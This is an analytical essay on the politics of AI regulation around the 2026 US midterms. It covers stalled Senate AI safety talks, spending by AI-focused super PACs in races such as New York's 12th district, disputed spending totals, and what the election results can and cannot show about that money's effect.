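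ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology also led more than two dozen advocates from the left and right in asking the White House to publish its voluntary testing framework. OpenAI was emailing congressional offices asking for "foundational AI safety legislation". So the senators had a crisis to respond to, along with expert advice, public pressure and support from a leading company.

They still didn't produce a bill in time. Within a day of the first report, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that by September 16 almost no time was left to pass anything before the elections. At the end of the month, they doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the senators could even introduce a bipartisan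 bill before the elections.

CAIP had been preparing for such a moment, but it had closed more than a year before. Even so, it isn't clear that funders were wrong to let it close. The senators' draft already included a power to block AI models much like the one CAIP had proposed. They couldn't agree on how much to regulate, and another group with a model bill might not have changed that.

### Two losing bets in New York

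The race for New York's 12th congressional district was supposed to show politicians how AI money could affect an election. The seat covers the middle of Manhattan and is safely Democratic, so the June primary effectively decided who would win it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

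WYSU (2026) reported that Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, but Lasher supported it too. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios.

Public First did no better. Its side spent much more and lost, although Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He was already expected to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to help him, according to Fortune (2026).

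Both sides say they didn't really lose. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Carson said he would welcome another fight like it because it drew attention to AI safety. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, replied in an article posted by Encode AI, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

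Calvin could be right about the backlash. A little-known candidate can benefit when rich opponents attack him, and Bores became nationally known. But Public First and its allies also paid for a lot of favourable advertising, which could explain his rise equally well. Encode had campaigned for state AI laws, so Calvin had a reason to favour the backlash explanation.

The effect on other politicians may have mattered more than who won the seat. Molly White, a technology critic who tracks the spending, told Michigan Public before the vote that whichever side won would use the victory to threaten other candidates. The result was too ambiguous to work well as a threat, but Leicht thinks such fights led congressional leaders to encourage members to avoid taking a position on AI. If so, Public First's spending may have helped deter some of the politicians the group wanted to encourage.

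### Counting the money

Published totals for AI election spending differ by tens of millions of dollars. Gage's $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker and covers independent expenditures that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by November 6. Stan's $79 million comes from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, and covers AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats. The trackers may include different committees, and neither figure was final, because post-election reports weren't due until December 3.

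Totals above $100 million need more care because they may include money that a group had raised but not spent. By mid-August, AI-focused committees had raised $107 million but spent only $55.5 million on federal races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The largest total, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than twice as much as the AI groups.

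Totals for single races vary too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks spent a total of $21.3 million for and against Bores. Gage also counts $21.3 million, but that figure covers only spending by Bores's supporters and includes committees outside Public First. In the South Carolina Senate race, figures for what Leading the Future's network spent on the Republican Darline Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

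The federal totals leave out some of the most important spending, on state politics and lobbying. Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California, and Leading the Future supported a candidate for governor of Florida. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures from the campaign finance group Issue One cited by Michigan Public. That is close to what all the AI super PACs had spent on federal races by mid-August 2026, and companies spend money on lobbying every year.

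### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. The table sorts the candidates Gage names by party and by the AI network that supported them. It leaves out Leading the Future's many wins in safe seats. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that favours the AI industry.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
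|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stronger rules | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Leading the Future, for lighter rules | Won: Moskowitz | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Alliance for a Better Future, for lighter rules | None named | Lost: Collins, Rogers, Hinson |

All five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate spent money to support them. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. A candidate's party was a better guide to the result than the candidate's AI backers. According to Stan, Fortune reached a similar conclusion from the closest races, where most Republicans supported by either side lost.

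The November results are also a poor measure of whether groups' spending in primaries worked. Public First put $960,000 into Rhett Marques's Republican primary in Alabama. He won the primary but lost the general election, so the money arguably worked and the campaign later failed for other reasons. Pete Ricketts, the only Republican winner in the table, got $263,000 from Public First for his primary in Nebraska. In the general election, a cryptocurrency network spent $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First can't take much credit for his victory.

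Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado is a better result for Public First. He campaigned on AI regulation, and the network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen funds, had spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in the primary. But he too was a Democrat challenging a Republican in an excellent year for Democrats.

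### The populists' perfect record

The Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. Gage, citing Politico, reports that all 11 of their targets lost, though these were only ten people because both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio. Hiscott and Hendrycks agree that Tomorrow Together got the result it wanted in all six of its races, but they write for the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund lobbies for AI rules.

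Nine of the ten were Republicans, and the groups chose many of them because they looked beatable. If each of the ten had an 80% chance of losing without any AI advertisements, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about 11% of the time. At 90% each, all ten would lose about 35% of the time. The races weren't independent, because a national swing towards Democrats hurt all nine Republicans at once, which made ten losses more likely. The losses are therefore compatible with the advertisements having had no effect.

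The defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because he was a Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist, so the swing between the parties can't explain it. AI money may have been a useful issue for his opponent. But Gomez was also an incumbent facing a challenger from his left in a year when voters were angry, and one race isn't enough to separate these explanations.

Voters were hostile to some parts of the industry. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Concerns about land, water and electricity bills could explain most of these results without any influence from AI safety groups.

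### Choosing races that look good afterwards

A political committee can make its strategy look successful by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised a 92% success rate in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

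Leading the Future's record has the same problem. According to Stan, WIRED reported that the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Assessments of its record therefore depend on which races count as competitive. Gage counts three competitive general-election races for the network, all of which it lost. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the South Carolina race.

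Even a record limited to close races wouldn't show what the money achieved, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. A group could learn more by sending its advertisements about AI to a random half of the voters on its mailing list and comparing how the two halves say they will vote. This would measure whether the advertisements persuade voters, but not whether they frighten politicians.

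Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, after heavy spending in the primaries. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. If the industry itself doubts that its election spending is a threat, legislators will be harder to convince. That could help advocates of regulation more than any seat they helped to win.

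### From seats to laws

The day after the elections, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He expected Democrats to have as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. He also thought Trump might sign such a bill after a humiliating defeat.

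The Senate arithmetic is plausible, but the prediction about Trump looked weaker two weeks later, when he spoke out against robust regulation. Winning over the four Republicans would also be hard for groups that helped defeat Republican candidates. Tomorrow Together's victories may have slightly enlarged the Democratic majority, but its staff would be poorly placed to ask a Republican senator for a vote. Public First could still ask, although it has helped elect few new Republicans.

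LaCasse reports that House Democrats had separately begun planning a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. One of its two main supporters, Bill Foster, visited CAIP's exhibition in 2025. Foster is a physicist with a long interest in AI, which may be why he went, so his support for the committee may not be a result of CAIP's work.

Advice from neutral groups is even harder to trace. Campaigners announce their endorsements and super PACs have to report their spending, but an adviser who talks a staff member out of a badly drafted clause leaves no public record. California's expert report is an exception because the governor asked for it publicly. The public record therefore makes campaigning look more important than advising, however much private briefings shaped these bills.
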